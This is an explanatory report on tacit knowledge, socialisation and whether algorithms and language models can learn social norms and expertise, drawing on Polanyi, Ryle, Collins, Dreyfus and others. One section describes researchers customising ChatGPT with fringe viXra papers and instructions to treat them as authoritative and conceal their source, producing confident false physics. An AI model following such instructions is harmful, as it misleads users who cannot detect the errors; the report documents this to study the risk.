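# Tacit knowledge, social upbringing and the limits of algorithms that make decisions or learn ethics from people

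## Tacit knowledge, upbringing and learning from examples

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how, and a guest at a funeral lowers his voice although nobody told him to. Philosophers have written about such knowledge since the 1940s, and critics of artificial intelligence have used the idea to argue that computers cannot do everything people can. Courts, hospitals and child-protection agencies now use algorithms, which in this report are computer procedures that turn the recorded facts of a case into a score or a recommendation. Engineers also train systems to behave acceptably by giving them records of what people do and approve of. Both practices raise the question of how much of what people learn by growing up among others a machine can learn, and whether it should learn all of it.

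Two recurring arguments about algorithms that make decisions or learn ethics from people start from socialisation, also called social conditioning. This is the process by which people absorb a group's norms from its example, approval and disapproval. A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour. The group upholds it with sanctions, which are penalties for breaking it that range from a frown to exclusion.

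The argument from tacit knowledge runs as follows.

1. Good decisions often depend on knowledge that the decision-maker uses but cannot fully state.
2. People acquire this knowledge through practice and upbringing, among others who correct them.
3. An algorithm has had neither. It works only from what its makers wrote into it or what its data contain.
4. So an algorithm lacks part of what good decisions depend on, and where that part matters it will do worse than a competent person.

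The argument from inherited prejudice is about machines that learn norms.

1. A machine that learns norms from people learns them from what people do, say or choose.
2. What people do, say and choose expresses their prejudices and bad habits along with their decency.
3. Nothing in the learning itself separates the prejudice from the decency.
4. So the machine takes in both.

The two arguments are slightly in tension, because one depends on machines failing to pick up something in human practice, while the other depends on their picking up a good deal that nobody meant to teach them. Anyone who accepts both needs to explain which parts of an upbringing a machine can pick up.

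### Knowing more than one can tell

The phrase that launched the subject, "we can know more than we can tell", was the starting point of a 1966 book by Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. The essay *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes it. Polanyi's example was that people can pick out a face they know from a million others but usually cannot say how. His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) had already pointed out that almost any description of a person also fits millions of other people. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the composite picture served only as one clue among others.

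Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend to the face as a whole and rely on its features without attending to them. If we turn our attention to the features one by one, they no longer help us recognise the face, much as a batsman misses the ball if he looks at his bat instead. He thought medical diagnosis worked the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it to patients.

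He allowed that such knowledge might eventually be explained. Researchers studying a cyclist's movements may discover how she balances, but his point was that she could ride before anyone had. He also thought that teaching a skill takes more than stating it, since the pupil has to work out by his own effort what the teacher's instructions leave out.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) made the related but separate point that knowing how to do something is an ability, which a person shows by doing it, and is different from knowing that something is true. Ryle imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Giving him a further maxim about when to use the others leaves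 the same problem, since he must apply that one intelligently too. Ryle concluded from this regress that no amount of knowledge of truths adds up to knowing how.

Polanyi claims that a skilled person cannot tell us what she knows, while Ryle claims that telling us would not be enough. Ryle granted that one can in principle always explain why a skilled performer tends to succeed, but he thought the explanation came after the skill: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." In his view, stated maxims are for learners and for experts in a moment of doubt.

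Ryle applied this to conduct as well as to chess and cookery, and one of his examples was knowing how to behave at a funeral. He wrote that we learn such things through practice, which others correct by criticism and inspire by example. He distinguished this training from drill, which produces blind habits like a circus seal's tricks. A trained person learns to judge her own performance and find her own mistakes.

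Some philosophers reject Ryle's division between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson treat knowing how as one kind of knowing that, and Paul Snowdon, on the same side, argued in 2003 against what he called the standard view. The dispute is about how to classify the knowledge, and both sides can accept that someone may recite every maxim and still play badly.

### Collins's three kinds

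The sociologist of science Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or, as Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, an expert may not realise what the other person needs to hear. His own example comes from the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that no scientist had succeeded from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had got something essential from personal contact. One such detail was the electrical behaviour of a lead at the top of the device. The lead had to be short, and some builders copied it without knowing that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes the fair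 objection that if nobody knew about the lead, it is hard to see whose knowledge it was. A clearer example is an expert who leaves out a step because it seems too obvious to mention.

Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and balancing on a bicycle is the standard case. Polanyi himself supplied a formula for it. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius r satisfies

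r ∝ v² / α.

No human uses this formula to ride, but Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might. In his view, the task can be written down, but the limits of human bodies and brains keep people from following the formula.

Collective tacit knowledge is unstated knowledge that belongs to a community, and a person acquires it only by taking part in the community's life. Riding the same bicycle through traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what drivers and pedestrians expect of one another, and so does speaking a language. Collins also mentions a martial artist who could win by smashing his opponent's head with a baseball bat, which would not be a right move by the community's criteria.

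Collins ranks the three by how strongly they resist being made explicit: relational weakly, somatic moderately and collective strongly. He thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that collective knowledge resists this "as far as we can foresee". He allows that some future genius might explain the social. Most real skills involve all three kinds. The next section discusses his argument, based on collective knowledge, that machines lack social understanding.

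According to the same critical essay, Collins classifies tasks and loses sight of knowledge. A robot that rides a bicycle by formula doesn't change how a human rider knows how to ride. This seems right about human knowledge, but Collins's classification is more useful for judging whether a machine can take over a job, because that question is about the task.

### What an upbringing passes on

Collins (2024) divides socialisation into stages in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. In the family, a child learns her first spoken language and moral concepts, including the difference between truth and lies. School adds written language and the beginnings of technical knowledge, and higher education or an apprenticeship adds the language and skills of a specialism. He compares the individual to a thermometer whose reading depends on the liquid around it.

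Much of what upbringing produces is competence. *Tacit knowledge* (2009), a post on the social science blog Understanding Society, gives the example of a person who gets through a formal dinner or a contentious union-hall argument. Such a person seems to have something closer to a rough map of what others expect than a list of beliefs about them. Without such a map, nobody could hold down a job or keep a friend for long.

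The same process passes on prejudice. Collins's diagram of the groups into which people are socialised includes plumbers, physicists, Christians and bird spotters, but also conspiracy theorists and neo-Nazis, and people enter all of them in the same way. A family can use the same frowns and silences to teach a child which fork to use and which neighbours to look down on, and she may learn both before she is old enough to ask for a reason. She may then find her view of the neighbours as hard to put into words as her grammar.

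Collins regards families with deviant values as outliers whose values a stable society does not reinforce. That leaves the harder case, in which prejudice is the norm and the wider society reinforces it daily. Ryle's contrast between drill and training helps somewhat here. If training makes people judges of their own performance, an upbringing can also equip them to criticise parts of what it taught them, though not everyone does so.

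### Written rules and fitted models

For most of the history of computing, a programmer who wanted a machine to do a task had to spell out every step. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the labour economist David Autor (2014) argued that engineers therefore cannot program a process that nobody explicitly understands. He called this constraint Polanyi's paradox, and his examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl and recognising a species of bird from a glimpse. The constraint limited the "expert systems" of the 1980s and 1990s. Their builders interviewed specialists and turned the answers into code, so the programs lacked whatever the specialists could not put into words.

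The argument from tacit knowledge was at first an argument about rules. Older programs contain only what someone has managed to state, and people cannot state their tacit knowledge, so these programs cannot contain it. This reasoning does not depend on any premise about upbringing or community.

A model fitted to examples works differently. Its builders collect past cases and give each one a label, the recorded answer that the model is trained to reproduce, such as a past decision or a rating. Write xᵢ for the recorded facts of case i and yᵢ for its label. The model is a formula f(x; w) with adjustable numbers w, often called weights, and training is a search for weights that make the total error

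Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

small, where L measures how far the model's output for a case lies from the label. The builders then apply the same formula to new cases. At no point does anyone have to state the rule that connects facts to answers. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, learns in this way too, with the next word of the text serving as the label.

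Labels usually come from people. Collins quotes Alan Blackwell's description of picture-recognition systems, which rely on answers from thousands of workers who are paid pennies. Blackwell thinks the performance looks human because it is human. A label therefore records what a person answered or did on a particular occasion, and it may be mistaken or unfair.

Researchers often measure how well a model has learned by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a bank's model gives five past borrowers a risk score. The two who defaulted scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the three who repaid scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

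Learning from examples removes the step on which the older argument relied. In 2014 Autor already described machine learning as an attempt to overcome Polanyi's paradox by inferring the rules that people apply tacitly, though he thought the remaining difficulties immense. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, judged AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" but unreliable with facts and numbers, the reverse of older computers. Collins has also changed his criticism. He grants that the newer systems undergo something much closer to human socialisation, but he now objects to what they learn from. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, extend this comparison between machine and human learning to the way scientists build knowledge. Defenders of the older argument now need to add that examples leave something out, or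 that only taking part in a community can supply it. The second possibility comes up again in the later discussion of AI agents that act among people.

### Four different gaps

People who discuss what machines lack tend to treat four different things as one. Suppose a bank officer decides on small-business loans, and a model makes a recommendation from each applicant's file.

The officer reads a business plan, finds it unserious, and cannot say why. Her knowledge is tacit, but the plan is in the file, so a model fitted to enough plans and repayment histories might respond to the same features without anyone naming them.

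Suppose instead that the applicant mentions, on his way out, that his brother will cover the first year's rent. The officer could state this in a sentence, and the model lacks it only because nobody entered it. Private information is any fact or impression that is available to the human decision-maker but missing from the algorithm's data, and it need not be tacit.

Some things may be impossible to learn from examples even when the records are complete. If a flood closes every shop in town, for example, the bank has to decide what counts as a reasonable excuse for paying late. No past file contains such a case, and the answer depends partly on what the town will come to see as fair. The view that a person can learn a community's standards only by living in it is a much more general claim of this kind.

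A person can also know something without caring about it. Ryle confessed that he often persuaded himself to smoke less while he was filling and lighting his pipe. A loan officer paid on commission may know that a loan will ruin the applicant and still approve it. Likewise, a model might predict the ruin accurately, but the system it belongs to could still approve the loan because the bank set it up to maximise fees. The bank would have to change that aim to prevent such loans, since better data would not help.

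When a person does better than an algorithm, the result by itself does not settle which of these gaps was responsible.

### What people approve of and what they ought to do

The last distinction, between descriptive and prescriptive claims, matters most for machines that learn norms. Descriptive claims are about what people do or approve of, such as "most members of this club would think it rude to bring a child to dinner." Prescriptive claims are about what people ought to do, such as "you ought not to bring a child to dinner." Someone can accept the first claim as a fact about the club and still reject the second. Ryle noticed something similar about maxims, which are naturally phrased as imperatives and, unlike reports, cannot be called true or false.

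Labels describe what people decided or said. "The committee rejected this applicant" is a fact about a committee, and "seven in ten people called this act wrong" is a fact about the people who answered, even though they were making a moral judgement. A model fitted to such labels predicts what the committee would do or what the public would say. The prediction becomes prescriptive when someone treats it as the decision, or as the verdict on how to behave. An AUC of 1 would mean that the model ranked every applicant the committee rejected as more likely to be rejected than every applicant it accepted. Neither this nor any other measure of agreement with the labels can establish whether the committee was right to reject them.

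## The bread machine and the argument that machines lack social understanding

In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita started developing a home bread machine. The first prototype made poor bread because the engineers could not mechanise kneading, a skill that takes bakers years to learn. A master baker could not tell them what they needed to know. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, therefore apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel, who was known for the best bread in the area. After imitating him and practising for a while, she noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. The team built this "twisting stretch" into the machine, which went on sale in the late 1980s and was a success.

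The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi told this story in 1995 to support a theory about how companies innovate. As Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, they held that tacit knowledge becomes explicit when somebody finds a metaphor, concept or model for it. On this account, Tanaka learned the baker's skill by working beside him and put it into words, and the engineers then built it into the machine and its manual. If that is right, a company can overcome Polanyi's paradox by sending someone to learn a skill as an apprentice and then describe it.

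Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins examined this claim in *The bread-making machine* (2007) by comparing how people make bread with and without a breadmaker. They concluded that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. The rest of its success comes from other people, whose help a master baker does not need. They call the machine a "social prosthesis" in a rearranged world. An artificial leg works in a similar way, because the rest of the body adjusts to what the leg cannot do.

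Those other people might do the parts of a baker's job that the machine does not. The manufacturer chooses recipes that suit the machine. The owner buys the right flour, weighs it, and works out what to bake when a guest cannot eat wheat. If the loaf collapses, she notices and throws it away.

Ribeiro and Collins probably go too far when they deny that the case involved making tacit knowledge explicit. The baker could not describe the twist and Tanaka could, so at least one piece of his tacit knowledge was put into words. Their better point is that the twist is a small part of what a baker knows, and that the rest is easy to overlook because the machine's owner supplies it without effort. Nonaka moved some way towards his critics in 2009, when he and Georg von Krogh placed tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum and accepted that nobody can represent the embodied knowledge at the tacit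 end.

### Salutes and greetings

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch had offered an explanation for why Matsushita could mechanise the twist and not the rest. The book divides actions into two types.

Mimeomorphic actions are actions that people want to do the same way every time, almost like machines. DevelopSense, a website about software testing, cites Collins and Kusch's example of a golf swing, from which the player tries to remove all variation. In a polimorphic action, the right movement depends on the social context. Collins and Thorne illustrate the difference with a salute and a greeting. A soldier can salute again by repeating the same movement. But someone who greets a colleague warmly at nine o'clock and then repeats the same words and handshake each time they pass in the corridor will seem to be joking or unwell.

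A machine can perform a mimeomorphic action by reproducing the movement, without understanding what the movement is for. Twisting dough seems to be one such action. Copying the movements of a greeting doesn't work, because the next occasion may call for different ones, and only someone who understands the occasion can tell which. Collins and Kusch concluded that machines can take over mimeomorphic actions, but that polimorphic actions will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future.

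### Rules, bodies and communities

This conclusion draws on three older arguments, all aimed at machines that follow rules or at the idea of a rule itself. They need testing again now that machines learn from examples.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument comes from his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who has learned to continue the series 0, 2, 4, 6 by adding two. When the teacher asks him to go on past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and when the teacher objects, he replies that he went on in the same way as before. The pupil's series and the teacher's can both be written as formulas, in which n is the number of steps taken from 0:

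teacher: f(n) = 2n

pupil: g(n) = 2n up to n = 500, and 4n − 1000 after that.

The two agree on every number up to 1000, so the pupil cannot tell which is right from the examples he has seen. Giving him a second rule to explain what "add two" means does not help, because he can misunderstand that one as well. So no rule contains the rules for its own application. Wittgenstein thought that people agree on how to go on because they have trained one another in a common practice. This argument is close to Ryle's regress about the chess player's maxims, but it goes further, since even simple arithmetic depends on such training.

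An ordinary computer program's instructions determine how it continues the series, but that does not settle whether other people would count the result as going on in the same way. The problem returns with learning systems, because f and g fit the past cases equally well and so have the same training error. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a real example, an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. It labelled pictures of horses correctly by detecting a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection and had the watermark too, so its good score did not reveal this.

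Like the pupil, the classifier generalised from its examples in its own way, by relying on the watermark. But most pupils learn to add, and a classifier trained on more varied pictures would have had to rely on something else. Wittgenstein's argument shows that neither rules nor examples guarantee agreement with a community, but it does not rule out a machine reaching such agreement.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus directed his argument at the artificial intelligence of his day. A programmer who wants a machine to act sensibly has to give it the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on the situation. Adding facts about relevance raises the same problem, because which of those apply also depends on the situation. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in the situation, so what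 matters stands out to them. A skilled driver sees that the car ahead is about to turn without working through the evidence.

AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go, suggests that Dreyfus was right about what skilled judgement is like but wrong that it requires a body. As Chuma and colleagues describe it, networks trained on expert games and on games against itself evaluate positions, a search looks ahead, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Nobody can write down those evaluations as rules, yet AlphaGo learned to make them without a body. Herbert Simon, who had argued in 1976 that discovery needs nothing tacit, was also half right. He thought a problem-solver needed a way to generate candidates, a test to recognise success, and search heuristics that people could in principle state. AlphaGo has the first two, but it guides its search with learned weights that nobody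 can read as heuristics.

Dreyfus's argument is stronger where success has no such exact test. *The Bread Making Machine*, a later Spanish-language study, applies a similar argument to the baker. It attributes his skill to familiarity with his surroundings, which lets him perceive them in ways that guide his actions, and it denies that the machine has such perceptions. That is surely true of Matsushita's machine, which repeated a movement its engineers had chosen. It is less obviously true of a robot with cameras and pressure sensors that has learned from thousands of batches of dough.

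Collins's argument puts the difficulty in the community and not in the body. In outline, it runs like this.

1. In polimorphic actions, what counts as doing the right thing depends on the social situation.
2. The community settles what each situation calls for, and its answers keep changing.
3. People keep up with these changes by taking part in the community's life.
4. A machine does not take part, so it will go wrong where its instructions or data are silent or out of date, unless people repair its mistakes.

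Machines' failures of social understanding are often hard to see because people constantly make allowances for machines, as they do for a foreigner who speaks their language badly. People may then credit the machine with understanding that they supplied themselves.

The fourth step was easier to defend in 1990, when Collins was writing about expert systems. A language model has learned from an enormous written record of people greeting, apologising to and offending one another, and it can adapt a letter of condolence to a close friend or to a distant employer. Writing such a letter is a clear example of a polimorphic action, so the prediction in *The Shape of Actions* needs at least some revision. Collins and Thorne acknowledge this progress but argue that such systems are still only partly embedded in human societies.

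### Davies's conditions

Budding defends the opposite view, that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. She takes her definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 sought a middle ground between storing rules explicitly and merely behaving in line with them. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform to the rule "pointy ears mean cat", but if the same animals in the pictures also have slit pupils, it conforms equally well to "slit pupils mean cat". This resembles Wittgenstein's problem, and Davies's answer was to look inside the network. He held that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a structure in the system that produces the behaviour, even though the rule is not written out anywhere.

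Budding explains his three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower clearly do.
- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism inside the network must account for all of them. Every sentence about the Eiffel Tower should pass through the same mechanism on the way to "Paris". A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition.
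- Syntactic structure: inputs with the same meaning must have some physical property in common inside the network, so that they all engage the common mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks of this type fail the last condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that his condition is too strict. Language models turn words into vectors (long lists of numbers), and words with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. She argues that closeness can substitute for an identical property if it leads similar inputs into the same processing.

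Her main evidence for that processing comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022), who located facts in a language model and then changed them. They disturbed the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This pointed to certain components in the middle layers. They then altered the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to differently worded prompts, and a model that placed the tower in Berlin also wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the model had stored each sentence separately, the edit would have affected only one of them.

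Budding calls this evidence preliminary and grants that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways. Her weaker condition also leaves open how close two vectors have to be. Still, the experiments are evidence against the view that a language model only looks up sentences it has seen.

Budding's conclusion is easy to misread because she uses "tacit" in a special sense. Anyone who knows where the Eiffel Tower is can say so, and so can the model. She calls the model's knowledge tacit only because an observer cannot read it off the weights without much work. She also leaves aside whether such structures count as knowledge in any stronger sense, so she doesn't show that a model has what the baker had, or what a tactful dinner guest has. The same kind of structure might encode a rule of etiquette that nobody has stated, but the editing experiments were about facts that people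 state all the time.

### What physicists don't read

Budding asks about structures inside a model, while Collins and Thorne ask which human conversations a model can learn from. The two papers overlap little, though Chuma and colleagues present the second as a reply to the first.

Their central example comes from a 2014 study by Collins. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent praised it as professionally done, but none of the physicists intended to follow it up. Collins used their explanations and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons why. Some concerned reputation. The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, and the author had little record of achievement. The journal's authors mostly cited one another. The paper also had the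 style of attacks on relativity theory, which physicists had stopped taking seriously. Collins added that physicists' training directs their attention towards some work and away from the rest.

Collins and Thorne argue that these judgements are almost entirely tacit and that physicists learn them by talking in small groups of experts, which language models do not take part in. This seems overstated, because "I have never heard of this journal" is an explicit reason, and a database of journals and citations could supply something similar. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at such criteria from written sources alone, but they object that a purely statistical standard would also exclude every new idea, since new ideas start with no written record. Physicists make exceptions, as when they gave a hearing to Joe Weber's claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone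 had believed. Collins and Thorne say that a community is most willing to do this for someone who has earned its respect. Knowing when to make such an exception is a better example of collective tacit knowledge than the eight reasons.

Their second line of evidence comes from the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. She picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C and shows a goat. The car is in A with probability 1/3 and in B with probability 2/3, so she should switch to B. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version in which the boxes had glass doors, and it still advised switching, although anyone could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think the improvement came from people discussing Fraser's example online, or from developers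 correcting the answer by hand, rather than from better reasoning.

To test this, they wrote a new version of the puzzle in April 2025, in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 language models they asked recommended switching. But a survivor who wants a goat should stay with A, which gives her one with probability 2/3, or take the visible goat in C if the host allows it. The researchers also explained the original puzzle to people and asked them about the new one. They received 14 replies and discarded four as unsuitable. All ten remaining respondents raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat, though several got the odds wrong.

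The human sample is tiny, but the difference would be large even if all four discarded replies had gone the other way. The cause is less clear. The models may have lacked social understanding, or they may have treated the story as irrelevant detail in a familiar exercise, as a student might in an exam. Collins and Thorne describe other cases of this kind as "overshadowing", in which a model responds to the much-discussed original of a problem and misses what has changed in the new version. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that a cat was already dead when it went into the box, and asked for the chance that it would be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%, as if he had asked about Schrödinger's cat. Such mistakes resemble those of the pupil who continues a series in his own way, and they can occur in questions that have little to do with social life.

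Collins and Thorne also predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle once enough people have written about it. This makes their explanation hard to refute, because they can attribute any later success to that writing. A fairer test would give successive models new, unpublished puzzles. Mathematics already provides a similar test. Collins and Thorne write that language models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions, but Chuma and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus, an agent built on language models, has proved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. These proofs were not in the written record. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines can contribute in fields whose procedures are so settled that research consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics with an automatic proof checker may be such a field, but then their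 claim about new questions should apply only where no such check exists.

Models can increasingly handle speech, and Collins and Thorne can imagine placing one among a group of physicists to learn from their conversations, as Collins did. Collins is not a physicist, but he has spent 45 years in the company of gravitational-wave researchers. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) mentions that he has twice passed a test in which judges try to tell a real expert from an imitator. His success is awkward for Dreyfus, since Collins did not acquire his understanding by working as a physicist. It is also somewhat awkward for Collins, because language models are good at language.

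He and Thorne answer that even Collins lacks the general apprenticeship in physics that comes before the specialism, and that people learn from others in a structured order, while models take in text haphazardly. They also worry that letting models learn continually from speech would be dangerous, because science depends on controlling who joins the conversation. These serious points are about access and the order of training, which people could change, so they are no longer reasons why a machine could not acquire collective tacit knowledge. Experiments are needed to find out what happens when artificial agents take part in a group and respond to its sanctions.

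### Chatbots with a fringe library

Collins and colleagues tried to show how little it takes to turn a fluent chatbot into an unreliable guide to science. Two physics professors in the group searched viXra, an online archive of mostly unorthodox papers, and selected ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists have measured this constant but have no accepted theory that predicts it.

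The researchers gave each set of papers to a customised version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-5.1, without retraining it. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and to avoid references that would lead back to viXra. Selecting the papers took about ten hours for each topic, and loading them and writing the instructions should take only a few more. The physicists then asked five questions about the constant and six about the waves, put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT, and marked the full answers out of ten.

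On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT received marks from 6 to 10 and the customised version from 0 to 2. The marks on the constant were similar. Ordinary ChatGPT described gravitational waves as ripples in spacetime. The customised version said that they were real but were oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum, and that LIGO, the observatory that first detected them, had found something other than ripples in spacetime. It also said that the constant followed from sphere packing, the golden ratio and several other theories, and presented these as supporting one another. The co-authors who were not physicists could not have spotted the errors without help.

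Collins and colleagues call this a demonstration, and it does demonstrate how easily someone could mislead the public in this way, though they did not test whether the public would believe the answers. The demonstration is also weak evidence about what the model lacks. The chatbots followed their instructions, and a physicist hired on the same terms could have written similar answers. The physicist would know that the answers were wrong, but the experiment could not show whether the model could tell, because the instructions ruled out the comparison that would have revealed this. To find out, the researchers could have supplied the fringe papers without comment and asked which deserved attention.

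One of their preliminary tests is more informative about expertise. They asked a group of language models to write a physics journal paper reporting the supposed detection of a merger between a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not detect a system containing such a heavy black hole, because the signal's frequency would be too low. The models were asked to write the paper, not check it, which may have lowered their score, but a specialist would probably have seen a problem in the first sentence and stopped.

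Collins and Thorne saw a similar danger in chatbots that nobody has customised. In April 2025 they asked 18 language models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model's answer was no. Collins and Thorne thought a politically sponsored flood of new papers might eventually change such answers, and they planned to keep asking. People can also change their minds when the literature changes, but on Collins's view specialists know whose papers to discount.

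### Knowledge that people could simply state

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained in Communications of the ACM that researchers make machines relearn from examples what people could simply tell them. This is almost the opposite of Collins's objection that machines miss what people cannot state.

Kambhampati was responding to the 2019 Turing Award lecture of Geoff Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who jokingly contrasted "intelligent design", or giving a computer knowledge about its task, with learning. Kambhampati agreed that learning was the right approach for recognising faces and voices, since people have no theory of how they do it. He thought researchers had then applied it to tasks that people understand well, and he called the result "Polanyi's revenge". One research group had taught a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, he wrote, when it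 could have used the puzzle's simple rules. Practitioners in industry apparently turned their written procedures into data so that a system could learn them back. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to hear about the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

Kambhampati acknowledged that such an employee might notice things the manual leaves out, and in a sense Tanaka learned to knead that way. But Kambhampati worried about what else a system picks up. A commercial program for detecting skin cancer had mistaken harmless moles for dangerous ones when surgeons' ink marks lay next to them. This is the same problem as with the horse and the watermark, and here a dermatologist could have stated in one sentence that the ink does not matter. Kambhampati also argued that people cannot easily contest a decision if the system that made it shares none of their concepts.

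Part of his complaint no longer applies, because language models accept instructions in ordinary words, and the fringe-science chatbots followed theirs too well. Telling a machine a rule also doesn't solve Wittgenstein's problem, since the machine still has to apply the rule to cases that its author did not foresee. But Kambhampati's point is still a useful check on the argument from tacit knowledge. When a machine lacks something that a person knows, the reason may be that nobody tried to put it into words, rather than that nobody could.

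### How good is the human judgement?

The argument from tacit knowledge compares an algorithm with a competent person, so it depends on how competent people usually are. Two scholars at Kozminski University in Warsaw disagreed about this in 2026. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak (2026) argued that artificial intelligence often makes organisations' decisions less rational even as it makes their predictions more accurate. He distinguished a thin rationality, which finds the best way to reach a fixed target, from a richer one, which includes noticing when the usual categories do not fit and asking whether the target is worth pursuing. He drew part of this richer notion from Dreyfus's account of expertise as perceiving what is relevant without reducing it to rules.

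Jemielniak described several ways algorithms weaken this capacity. They optimise a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and staff defer to their recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them. They also remove the context of a case. His example, from Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare offices, is a homeless person whom an automated system turns away because the form requires a fixed address. The system cannot detect that its own category is the problem. He argued that these effects together lead organisations to stop questioning their premises, because precise answers discourage questions.

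In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, his colleague Przegalinska (2026) accepted that these problems are real but replied that he had compared algorithms with an idealised picture of human judgement. Organisations suppressed awkward questions long before they had algorithms. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön found in the 1970s that organisations tend to correct errors within their existing norms without questioning the norms. Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster showed how the routines of a human institution kept people from recognising that something was going wrong. Przegalinska also objected that examples of algorithmic failure cannot support a general conclusion about algorithms, just as examples of bad committee decisions would not prove that committees are irrational. She argued that whether people and algorithms together do better than people alone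 is an empirical question, and that the evidence so far is mixed.

She seems to be right about the comparison. Jemielniak lists what good judgement requires and shows that algorithms lack it, but he does not show how often human decision-makers have it. His argument still has some value, because an official who can recognise an absurd category at least has the chance to act on it, while software that only checks the form does not. But a clerk who is tired, or whose supervisor penalises anyone who departs from the form, may also turn the homeless applicant away.

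## Emergency doctors and what a risk score leaves out

Researchers have compared expert judgement with formulas since the 1920s. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. For each, he counted how many of 21 recorded facts, such as age and previous offences, experts regarded as favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and that they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

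By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction clinical if a person reached it by thinking over the evidence, and statistical if it came from a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table. The fixed procedure did at least as well in every study. (Meehl had credited one to the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be wrong and it should have counted as a tie.)

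In several of these studies the clinicians also had more information. In 1943 Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of new college students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

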